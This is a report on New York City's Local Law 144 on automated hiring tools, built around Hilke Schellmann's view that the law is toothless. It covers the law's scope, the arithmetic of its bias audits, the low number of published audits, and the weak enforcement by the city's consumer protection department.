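# Hilke Schellmann's assessment of New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools

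## What Local Law 144 requires and how Schellmann came to judge it

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which it defines as software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and so substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have had advance notice. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report on AI policy by the New York City Public Advocate, describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. Supporters likened it to the city's rule that chain restaurants must print calorie counts, which became a national model. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that critics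 thought the standard weak and did not want federal lawmakers to copy it.

Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter, called the law "absolutely toothless" in February 2024. She had won an Emmy for the documentary *Outlawed in Pakistan* before she joined New York University's journalism faculty in August 2017 (NYU Journalism, 2017), where she is now an associate professor. She told Knight Science Journalism (2024) that she became interested in the subject in late 2017, when a Lyft driver said a "robot" had interviewed him for a job as an airport baggage handler. The following April she watched HireVue, a video-interview company, present software that judged candidates by their facial movements and tone of voice. "It seemed like magic," she recalled to Quartz, but when she asked about the science behind it, she concluded that there was none. NYU Journalism's *Hilke Schellmann* lists her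 work, including a Wall Street Journal piece on hiring software in September 2018, a series for MIT Technology Review in 2021 and her book *The Algorithm*, published in January 2024. For the book she interviewed more than 200 people and tested the products herself by posing as a candidate; she got high marks for her English after speaking German to transcription tools. In *CITP’s Hilke Schellmann Studies AI’s Impact on Facts, Society* (Ali, 2026), she described a current project on whether résumé-reading software disadvantages older applicants, a bias that Local Law 144 does not require anyone to test for.

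### From bill to enforcement

The law began as a bill that Laurie Cumbo, the council's majority leader, introduced in 2020 to regulate companies that sell hiring software. According to the official summary, reproduced by the trade association CDIA, the bill would have banned the sale of any tool that had not been audited for bias in the previous year, and sellers would have had to include a yearly audit service at no extra cost. *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* (Maurer, 2020) describes the same duty on vendors. The council then dropped the ban on sales and put the duty on employers who use the tools. It also made the notice requirement stricter, replacing disclosure to candidates within 30 days with ten business days' notice before the tool is used.

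The council passed the amended bill by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021. It became law when Mayor Bill de Blasio returned it unsigned on 13 December. Businesses put up little resistance. HireVue welcomed the bill, the Greater New York Chamber of Commerce did not expect it to be a great burden, and Pymetrics, a vendor that already published fairness audits, had lobbied for it. The stronger objections came from people who wanted regulation. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told O'Brien that the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard" for audits, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, expected the requirements to be "very easy to meet". The two had written an opinion article on the bill with Schellmann eight months earlier.

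Local Law 144 is short and left many details to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency that enforces it. DCWP settled the fines first, in a rule that took effect on 5 August 2022, according to its page *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). It published draft rules for the rest on 23 September 2022 and held a hearing on 4 November, then published a second draft on 23 December and held another hearing on 23 January 2023. HR Brew (2023) reported that employers wanted to know what a bias audit consisted of and who counted as an independent auditor.

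The answers are in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also lists the changes made between drafts. The second draft barred auditors who worked for the employer or the vendor, or had a financial interest in either. It also revised the calculation for tools that give scores and the definition of an automated employment decision tool, the latter "to ensure greater focus". After the second hearing, DCWP let auditors leave very small groups out of the comparison and required them to report how many candidates they could not place in any group.

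The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but nobody was enforcing it. Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* notes that DCWP postponed enforcement to 15 April. The National Law Review reported that, when DCWP announced the final rules, it postponed enforcement again to 5 July 2023, almost twenty months after the vote.

### The duties and the fines

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) first requires that an auditor has examined the tool no more than one year before the employer uses it. The auditor must at least test for "disparate impact", meaning a difference in how the tool treats groups, by sex, race and ethnicity. The audit need not cover disability or age. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product and give the result to its customers, but the employer is responsible if the audit is missing or out of date.

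The auditor normally works from records of the tool's real use. These may come from several employers, provided that the employer relying on the audit has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no threshold for significance and no requirements for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from. The pooled employers also need not have been filling the same kind of job. A company hiring accountants can therefore publish figures that come largely from other companies' warehouse applicants, from which a reader would learn little about how the tool treats accountants.

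The employer's second duty is to publish a summary of the audit. Before using the tool, it must post on the employment section of its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios described below, and the date it began using the tool. It may instead post a clearly labelled link to another site with this information. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

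The third duty is to notify candidates and employees who live in the city. At least ten business days before using an AEDT, the employer must tell them that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It may do this by letter, by email or in the job posting, and for job applicants a general notice on its website is enough. It must also disclose what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

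The statute requires the notice to let candidates request an alternative process, but DCWP's final rule states that nothing in it obliges an employer to provide one. An employer may therefore refuse the request unless some other law, such as disability law, requires an accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), prompted by a state audit of DCWP's enforcement, lists the same three duties but describes this provision as a right to "opt out", which makes it sound stronger than it is.

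The law sets a maximum fine of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though summaries usually give the $500 as a fixed amount. DCWP set its standard fine for a first violation below $500, according to the schedule that Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) reproduced. The fine rises if the employer fails to answer the case.

| Violation | Range in the statute | DCWP's standard charge | Charge on default |
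|---|---|---|---|
| First | up to $500 | $375 | $500 |
| Second | $500 to $1,500 | $1,350 | $1,500 |
| Third and later | $500 to $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Each day on which an employer uses a tool without a valid audit or a published summary is a separate violation. The maximum penalty for thirty days of use is $44,000, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. Failures to notify applicants count separately, so an employer with thousands of applicants could in principle owe far more. These sums are small for a large company but not negligible, and an employer would owe them in full only if DCWP brought a case and charged every day of violation.

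Under the law, employers can be fined only for missing paperwork. On DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the public can report an employer that had no audit done, posted no summary or gave no notice. A candidate who believes the tool itself discriminated must instead go to the city's Commission on Human Rights or to court, as the statute still allows.

### The arithmetic of the audit

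For a tool that picks candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job. The tool advances 120 of the men, a selection rate of 30%, and 66 of the women, a rate of 22%. Men have the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00 by definition. The women's impact ratio is 22% divided by 30%, or 0.73.

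Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is below that threshold. The tool advanced 66 women and would have had to advance 72 to reach 0.8.

The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and ethnicity and for each combination of these with sex. The combinations can reveal gaps that the broader comparisons hide, but they also make the groups smaller. In the example audit that DCWP published with its rule, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979, close to parity, while Native American women have 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women who applied. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90. An auditor may exclude a group this small, with less than 2% of the data, from the impact ratios, but must justify the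 exclusion and still publish the group's numbers.

Many tools only give a score and leave the recruiter to decide whom to call. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In DCWP's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82.

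Splitting the sample at the median discards much of the information in the scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the twenty highest scores all belong to men, a recruiter who interviews the top twenty will see no women.

A bad ratio has no consequence under Local Law 144. Neither the statute nor the rule contains the four-fifths threshold or any other pass mark, and DCWP's guidance confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" based on an audit's results. The employer in the first example may post its 0.73 and keep using the tool. The law requires only that the audit exist and that the public can read a summary of it. Press coverage at the time of the vote gave a different impression, with O'Brien describing a ban on hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate.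 DCWP's own "culture fit" sample includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and a tool with that result would still satisfy the law.

Federal, state and city discrimination law still applies to the employer, and a published ratio of 0.73 could help a rejected candidate build a case. But that liability existed before 2021. When the bill passed, Givens similarly complained that late changes had left it requiring little more of employers than civil rights law already did.

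### Schellmann's recorded comments

Schellmann's interventions on the law, or on the bill that preceded it, fit into a short list.

- 17 March 2021: with Stoyanovich and Givens she published "We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology" in The New York Times. The article urged the council to strengthen the bill, according to Keller (2021), in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias in the Use of A.I*.
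- January 2024: *The Algorithm* appeared, with a wider case for public scrutiny of hiring software.
- 18 February 2024: SHRM, the professional association for human-resources staff, published an article by its reporter Roy Maurer that quotes her on the law. She was responding to *Null Compliance* (2024), which had found few employers posting audits.

Schellmann called the law "toothless", but the record behind that verdict is thin. The 2021 article has three authors and predates the text that the council passed. In her January 2026 interview with Ali, she discussed hiring software at some length but did not mention Local Law 144. Most of what she has said about the law as enacted is in Maurer's SHRM article, which quotes about 130 words from her and paraphrases her in a few lines. The one explanation she gave there for "toothless" was that employers have wide discretion over whether to comply.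 She also said that disclosure alone would not necessarily solve the problem of bias, which is the closest her quoted remarks come to addressing the law's lack of a pass mark. She is not quoted on the fines. Guru Sethupathy, another expert in the article, whose company FairNow sells bias audits, called them "very small".

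## Which tools the law covers

Schellmann supports her complaint about employers' "wide discretion" with an argument that the SHRM article only paraphrases. She said vendors and employers have argued that they are exempt from an audit because humans make the final decision after reviewing the software's rankings. She answered that many employers use automated tools early in hiring, to screen applications and reject candidates, and that those tools deserve scrutiny. The article implies but does not state that the human whose judgement is supposed to justify the exemption never sees the candidates whom software rejects in the first round.

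Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, a question DLA Piper says requires a "highly fact-specific analysis". An employer that decides it is exempt publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

The article's best-known phrase about the law's scope, that it "very narrowly defines" AEDTs, comes from Guru Sethupathy of FairNow, not Schellmann. He added that it is "very hard to dispute that a human is not in the loop somewhere". The article's reporter went further and misread the law, writing that the final version covers only tools used "without any human oversight".

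### The definition and DCWP's three tests

The full definition in New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and only where an employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It excludes tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, and gives junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases as examples. The council did not define "substantially assist". DCWP did so in its rules, which set three alternative tests. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, has an example of each:

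- The employer relies on the output alone. Résumé-screening software determines who gets an in-person interview.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion. Recruiters and software both score the applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Recruiters pick ten people to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

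The law covers a tool that meets any one of the tests. Humans take part in the second and third examples, so human involvement alone does not exempt a tool.

The law can cover a tool even when a human makes the final decision. The statute defines an employment decision as screening candidates, and under DCWP's guidance an employer must comply if a tool substantially helps it to screen people "at any point in the hiring or promotion process". In one example in DCWP's final rule, an employer uses software only for early résumé screening and still needs an audit. Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm (2023), in *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law*, report that DCWP officials stressed the same point at meetings with businesses in May 2023.

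The vendors' argument, as Schellmann reported it, is therefore wrong in law. A better argument would be that recruiters consider the score alongside other factors and give it no more weight than any of them. Brenner and Slowik, Proskauer lawyers who advise employers, say the audit rules do not apply if the tool merely provides "one data point among several". That is a little too generous, because the law still covers the tool if its data point carries the most weight.

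Two kinds of early screening do fall outside the law. The rule covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. A hand-written filter that rejects everyone without five years' experience, for example, would seem to be exempt, however many applicants it removes. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. Ray, Sislak and Freedberg, in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*, conclude that an employer may run an AEDT over a database of résumés and invite the people it selects to apply without triggering any of the duties. Schellmann's criticism applies fully in this case, because the people the software passes over may never learn that there was a job.

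### Four employers

Suppose that four employers in the city buy the same machine-learning tool, which scores each applicant out of 100.

The first employer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without anyone reading their applications. The law covers this use because the score is the only factor in those rejections, even if recruiters interview the remaining applicants at length and choose among them on other grounds.

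The second employer combines the score with an interview rating and a work sample, giving the score half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The law covers this too, because the score has more weight than any other single criterion. It doesn't have to outweigh the others combined, so weights of 34%, 33% and 33% would also bring the tool under the law.

The third employer gives the same three factors equal weight. Because a tie is not "more than any other criterion", the law does not cover the tool unless the employer also uses it to overrule its recruiters. The second employer could get the same result by raising the interview to 40%, cutting the score to 40% and leaving 20% for the work sample. It would then need no audit, even though the software would count for more than it does at the third employer, or at one with weights of 34, 33 and 33.

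One score can also dominate the result even when the employer's formula weights all scores equally. If the tool's scores run from 20 to 95, while interviewers and work-sample markers give everyone between 70 and 80, a candidate can gain at most 20 points on a rival from the two human ratings combined. Anyone who leads by more than 20 points on the software's score will therefore finish ahead. The rule does not specify whether "weighted" refers to the formula or to the score's actual influence on the result, and an employer would naturally point to the formula.

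The fourth employer's software ranks 1,000 applicants by score, and recruiters read the top 50 applications and hire from those. This is the hard case, and the closest to the practice Schellmann described.

Whether the law applies depends on how many decisions one counts in the hiring process. The employer will say there was only one, whom to hire, and that people made it after reading applications and holding interviews, with the ranking as a minor aid. But the process can also be described as two decisions, first whose applications to read and then whom to hire. The ranking alone settled the first, since nobody considered anything else about the 950 applicants whose applications went unread.

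DCWP's rule and guidance support the second description. The rule includes rankings among the outputs it covers, and it defines screening as determining whether a candidate "should be selected or advanced". A candidate advances when a recruiter reads their application, and the guidance covers screening at any point. On this reading, the fourth employer relies on the output alone, as the first does, and needs an audit.

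Some doubt remains, because the employer can reply that it never determined anything about the 950, since their applications are still in the system and a recruiter could have scrolled further. None of the examples in DCWP's slides deals with a list that recruiters stop reading partway through. The answer probably depends on what recruiters usually do. If they always stop at 50, the ranking works as a cut-off score. If they also look up staff referrals or search the lower ranks for a particular skill, the ranking is one criterion among several, and the question is again how much weight it carries. The evidence for either account is in the employer's own records. DCWP's slides advise employers to record how they used each tool and what other methods they used, but only as a compliance tip.

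The numbers in the example are plausible for a popular vacancy. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, wrote in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rule, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, about 29 for each. It said it needed data analytics to process them but did not describe its method. With that many applications, an employer will reject most unsuccessful applicants at the first sift, so its account of that stage matters more than its account of the final choice.

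### The dispute over scope

Complaints about the definition predate the law. In November 2020, Cahn (2020), speaking for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, urged the council to "dramatically expand" the definition in the original bill. The dispute grew in September 2022, when DCWP published its three tests, under which "substantially assist" meant something close to "decide". This first draft covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. That December, the second draft narrowed the tests further by deleting "or modify". If a panel ranks ten finalists and the software's scores then reorder them without eliminating anyone, the first draft would probably have covered the software and the second probably would not.

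At the hearing on that draft in January 2023, seven of the ten speakers said the scope was too narrow, according to HR Brew. One was Selvena Brooks-Powers, the council's majority whip, who had voted for the law. "Human decision-making always has some role to play in the hiring process," she said. Rafael Espinal, a former council member who ran the Freelancers Union, said the limits would make the law "practically useless". HR Brew's account of the draft mentions only the test of relying on the output alone. Brooks-Powers's objection is strongest against that test and weaker against the other two, which assume that people are involved.

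Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* made the criticism closest to Schellmann's. The research institute pointed out that employers seldom use these tools for final decisions and instead use them to sort applicants into pools from which humans choose. It suspected that most job seekers scored by an algorithm would go unprotected. The department's later guidance on early screening addresses part of this criticism, at least where the sorting decides who goes forward. It does not help an applicant whose score a recruiter saw alongside a résumé and an interview video.

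That situation is normal, according to BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms. In its letter, printed in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the firm said it was "extremely rare" for an employer to use a tool in a way that met any of the three tests. Interview software usually shows its scores next to other information, so an employer can always point to something else it considered. Credo AI, which sells compliance software, added that very few organisations measure how much weight they give a tool. Both companies stood to gain customers from a wider definition, but law firms and campaigners that don't sell audits made the same prediction. Sanford Heisler Sharp, which represents workers, expected employers to describe every use of an algorithm as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor dominates. The Center for Democracy & Technology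 warned that recruiters could rubber-stamp a tool's "recommendations" and so keep it outside the law. It proposed covering any output that is "an important or significant factor" in a decision.

Employers and vendors wanted the law to cover fewer tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to delete the tests on weight and overruling, which would have left only tools that decide alone. It also wanted an exemption for software that searches résumés for skills or experience, and argued that limits on such tools would lead businesses to consider fewer candidates during a labour shortage. ADP, a payroll and personnel company, welcomed the three tests because they kept the law from covering "supplemental uses of machine learning". Amanda Blair, an employment lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM that some people had thought the original definition covered too many tools. She also described a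 "huge burden" on personnel departments, which had to understand each tool and then decide whether it met the definition.

The worry about ordinary software has some basis. The statute excludes spreadsheets and spam filters, but a modern recruitment system has dozens of features that sort or suggest. If "substantially assist" had been left undefined, as BABL AI wanted, employers would have been unsure whether the law covered many of these features. Blair's point about the burden is a weaker defence of DCWP's version. To apply the test on weight, an employer has to know how much each factor influenced its recruiters, which is harder to establish than whether they saw a score. A rule covering every score or ranking that recruiters see when they screen applicants would include more tools and be easier to apply.

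DCWP's final rule of April 2023 gave neither side what it wanted on the three tests. It kept all of them and left out "or modify". The rule also loosened the separate definition of machine learning, reducing the draft's three conditions to two. Merve Hickok, who chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told HR Brew that hardly any tool would meet all three conditions in the draft.

The definition appears unchanged in the city's published law as of December 2026. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) lists only the 2021 law as its source, and DCWP's page for the rule shows no version after the one that took effect in July 2023. The New York City Council reused the definition in *Local Law 25* of 2026, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In October 2026, while the council was considering new AI bills, Tomkowitz (2026) renewed the Chamber's objection in *Committee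 of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, warning that broad definitions could capture "routine software tools". None of the bills his testimony describes would amend Local Law 144.

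## Few published audits and weak enforcement

Schellmann called the law "absolutely toothless" in February 2024. Employers had been liable to fines for seven months by then, but a city spokesperson told SHRM that DCWP had received no complaints. The experts in the article agreed that the agency acts on complaints. Schellmann said there were none because "most job applicants would not even know AI is being used", since companies were not posting audits.

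Schellmann described a circular problem. An employer that ignores the law posts no audit and sends no notice, so its applicants have no reason to suspect a violation, and an agency that waits for complaints never learns of one. An employer that posts a sloppy audit is more likely to be reported, because anyone can read the audit.

DCWP did not have to wait for complaints. It could have written to large employers at any time and asked what software they use. *Null Compliance*, the study Schellmann was responding to, stated that the law gives the agency no proactive powers of investigation. Amanda Blair of Fisher Phillips disagreed, telling SHRM that DCWP considers its powers broad and has opened investigations on its own initiative under other laws. The New York State Comptroller, whose office later audited DCWP's enforcement, agreed with Blair. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State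 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors found that Local Law 144 allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempts it.

### The search for audits and notices

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices between 24 October and 9 November 2023 (SHRM dated the search to January). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then verified what the students found. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

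The 5% audit rate is probably too high for city employers in general. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, but the researchers also added employers from a pilot search, which had found 14 with audits. They then drew 391 names at random from the pool of 511, which would on average keep ten or eleven of those 14. More than half of the 18 audits may therefore come from employers that were in the pool because they had an audit. The count of notices is more likely to be too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers send to applicants afterwards.

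The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer violated the law or was never covered by it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from its term for this uncertainty. The study gives seven possible explanations for a missing audit, with differing legal consequences.

| Why a student might find nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
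|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but is withholding the results | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still post the audit |
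| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Null compliance means the public cannot tell whether an employer is complying with the law, though an agency with investigators could find out.

Consumer Reports also emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies also produced two audits that the search had missed. One company said that, to comply with the law, it had chosen not to use AEDTs for New York City jobs, though it used them elsewhere. This is evidence against the word "absolutely", though it is only one company's account of itself.

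Even specialists struggled to find audits, because DCWP keeps no central collection of them. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found only five companies' results in an early search, despite tips from lawyers and auditors. Some of the notices that students found said the company did not use an AEDT. Others said it did not rely solely on one, which does not exempt it from the law. Schellmann was right that few applicants would learn about a tool this way.

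### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They obtained 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or positions. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although an employer needs a new audit each year if it keeps using the tool.

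The results look very different depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level that suggests possible discrimination, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), and a single low one puts it in that 53%. The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women overall.

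Even a good ratio may mean little, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their ratio would be 0.60. If the tool advanced them all, the women's rate would be 95 out of 150, or about 63%, and their ratio would be 1.27.

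Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They conceded that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Other audits had little connection with the employer's hiring. In some of the 16% of reports that used test data, auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how a tool treats real people. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue tools, and the reports appeared to share some underlying results. Such pooling may be lawful, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. For 86% of the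 audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

Auditors had similar complaints. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Some said vendors were reluctant to hand over data. One auditor said that DCWP's guidance barely mentioned how to select data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another said a client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. DCWP's rules prohibit such guesses.

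The interviewees saw some benefits. One said the audits had led clients to document their systems and think about responsible use. Another called the law a "first pancake", bound to come out badly but necessary for the next ones. Many of the interviewees sold audits or related advice, so they had an interest in clients taking the law seriously.

### Why employers stay silent

Schellmann thought that applicants did not complain because employers published so little, but Guru Sethupathy of FairNow told SHRM that the duty to publish was itself discouraging employers from complying. He argued that good audits are nuanced and that the public can misread raw impact ratios. DCWP's own example audit supports him on this point, since one more selection would have raised a small group's ratio above 0.8.

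Blair described disclosure as a risk for employers because it invites scrutiny, whereas waiting lets them first see what DCWP treats as a violation. Employers that didn't disclose their tools had faced very few consequences by then.

Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. In *Null Compliance*, Groves and colleagues report that auditors told them clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

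*Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. The study puts the maximum fine for a year's violation at $547,500 and says federal or private cases can cost much more. Yet one federal case it cites, against iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000. The small chance of having to pay a fine is therefore probably more important than its size. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

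Sethupathy's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why employers withhold audits than as a case against publishing them. Many employers published low ratios anyway, and without published audits researchers could not have discovered the missing data or the random scores. If employers withhold audits because they fear what will happen when people read them, the duty to publish puts some pressure on them, but nobody enforces it.

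### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, who also summarised the findings, work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law.

The auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about AEDTs, and DCWP's online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint.

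Real complaints remained extremely rare throughout the audit period, and DCWP had not examined why. Schellmann's explanation, that applicants would not have known there was anything to report, is still plausible for most of them. But the test calls suggest a second cause that she did not mention. An applicant who did know and phoned the city had perhaps a one-in-four chance of reaching the right agency, so some people may have tried to complain even though the spokesperson reported zero complaints in 2024.

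DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP has not established that any of the 17 was an actual violation.

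The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the missed violations. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so DCWP was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. The review could not detect employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing, the kind Schellmann was worried about.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and monitoring of the yearly deadline. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully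 investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

These refusals left the circular problem unsolved. A better complaints line helps only applicants who already suspect a violation. DCWP's statement about widespread non-compliance is also weak evidence, because the agency had hardly looked at employers without published audits.

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, became DCWP's commissioner around the start of 2026, soon after the audit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a more aggressive agency that has a larger budget and staff under Mayor Zohran Mamdani and whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. It notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and advises companies to inventory their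 automated employment decision tools.

Levine has already won large sums under other laws. DCWP's new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out the administration's AI strategy in an autumn speech and emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, and similar data analysis could help DCWP find employers that use hiring software but have posted no audit.

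There is little sign yet that this has happened. DCWP appears to have announced no fines under Local Law 144 by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began. It may have dealt with some employers privately, since Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare, which implies there were some. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins, listed three important developments in employment AI law. The one from New York City was the Comptroller's finding of "significant enforcement gaps".

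In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate called more broadly for AI regulation, citing Local Law 144 as an example of cities acting without comprehensive national legislation. BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance* summarises the priorities as transparency, privacy and public education. More public education could help applicants recognise a violation, but they would still find it hard to identify an employer that stays silent.

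"Toothless" therefore still describes how the law has worked for most employers, but it describes DCWP's powers less accurately. DCWP could already investigate and fine employers when Schellmann made her remark, and it now has more staff and a commissioner willing to use such powers elsewhere. A penalty against an employer that had published nothing would be the clearest evidence of change, because DCWP would have had to establish for itself that the employer was using a covered tool.

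## What Schellmann would have instead

Schellmann doubts that disclosure protects job applicants, because few can risk acting on it. "Job applicants are often forced consumers," she told SHRM, and people who want a job will probably not refuse a hiring process just because it involves AI. Local Law 144 lets employers refuse any request for an alternative, so applicants who learn that software will score them can either accept it or withdraw.

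She had the same complaint about Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019. The act requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to disclose this and get the applicant's consent first. This is formally stronger than New York's notice requirement, which doesn't require consent, but Schellmann called both laws "well intended but not very helpful". The philosopher Evan Selinger (2024) was also unimpressed by the consent laws in Illinois and Maryland in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a review of her book. He wrote that people with little bargaining power are wary of withholding consent when they might miss an opportunity.

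Notice also lets applicants with disabilities ask for an accommodation, and lets rejected applicants complain or sue. In Rocket-Hire's *Spirits in the empirical world*, a podcast recorded shortly before her book came out, Schellmann recalled that firefighter applicants used to know what physical test they faced, and that women had challenged such tests in court. But notice does little for applicants if employers can ignore their requests. Schellmann also said that vocational counsellors had asked employers to accommodate deaf and hard-of-hearing applicants in video interviews and never heard back.

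Julia Stoyanovich, who wrote the 2021 opinion article with Schellmann and Alexandra Givens, has more faith in notices. She told DCWP in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023) that she did not consider the bias audit the most important part of the law. She wanted applicants to see a short, standard label listing the factors a tool uses, both before the screening and after the decision. Applicants who can't risk refusing a tool could still use such a label to contest a rejection. The city's existing notice is a rough version of the first label, but the law requires nothing like the second.

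### Bias and validity

Schellmann mainly asks whether hiring software finds people who can do the job. Psychologists call this validity, meaning that a tool measures what it is supposed to measure and predicts performance at work. The city's bias audit requires no evidence about performance.
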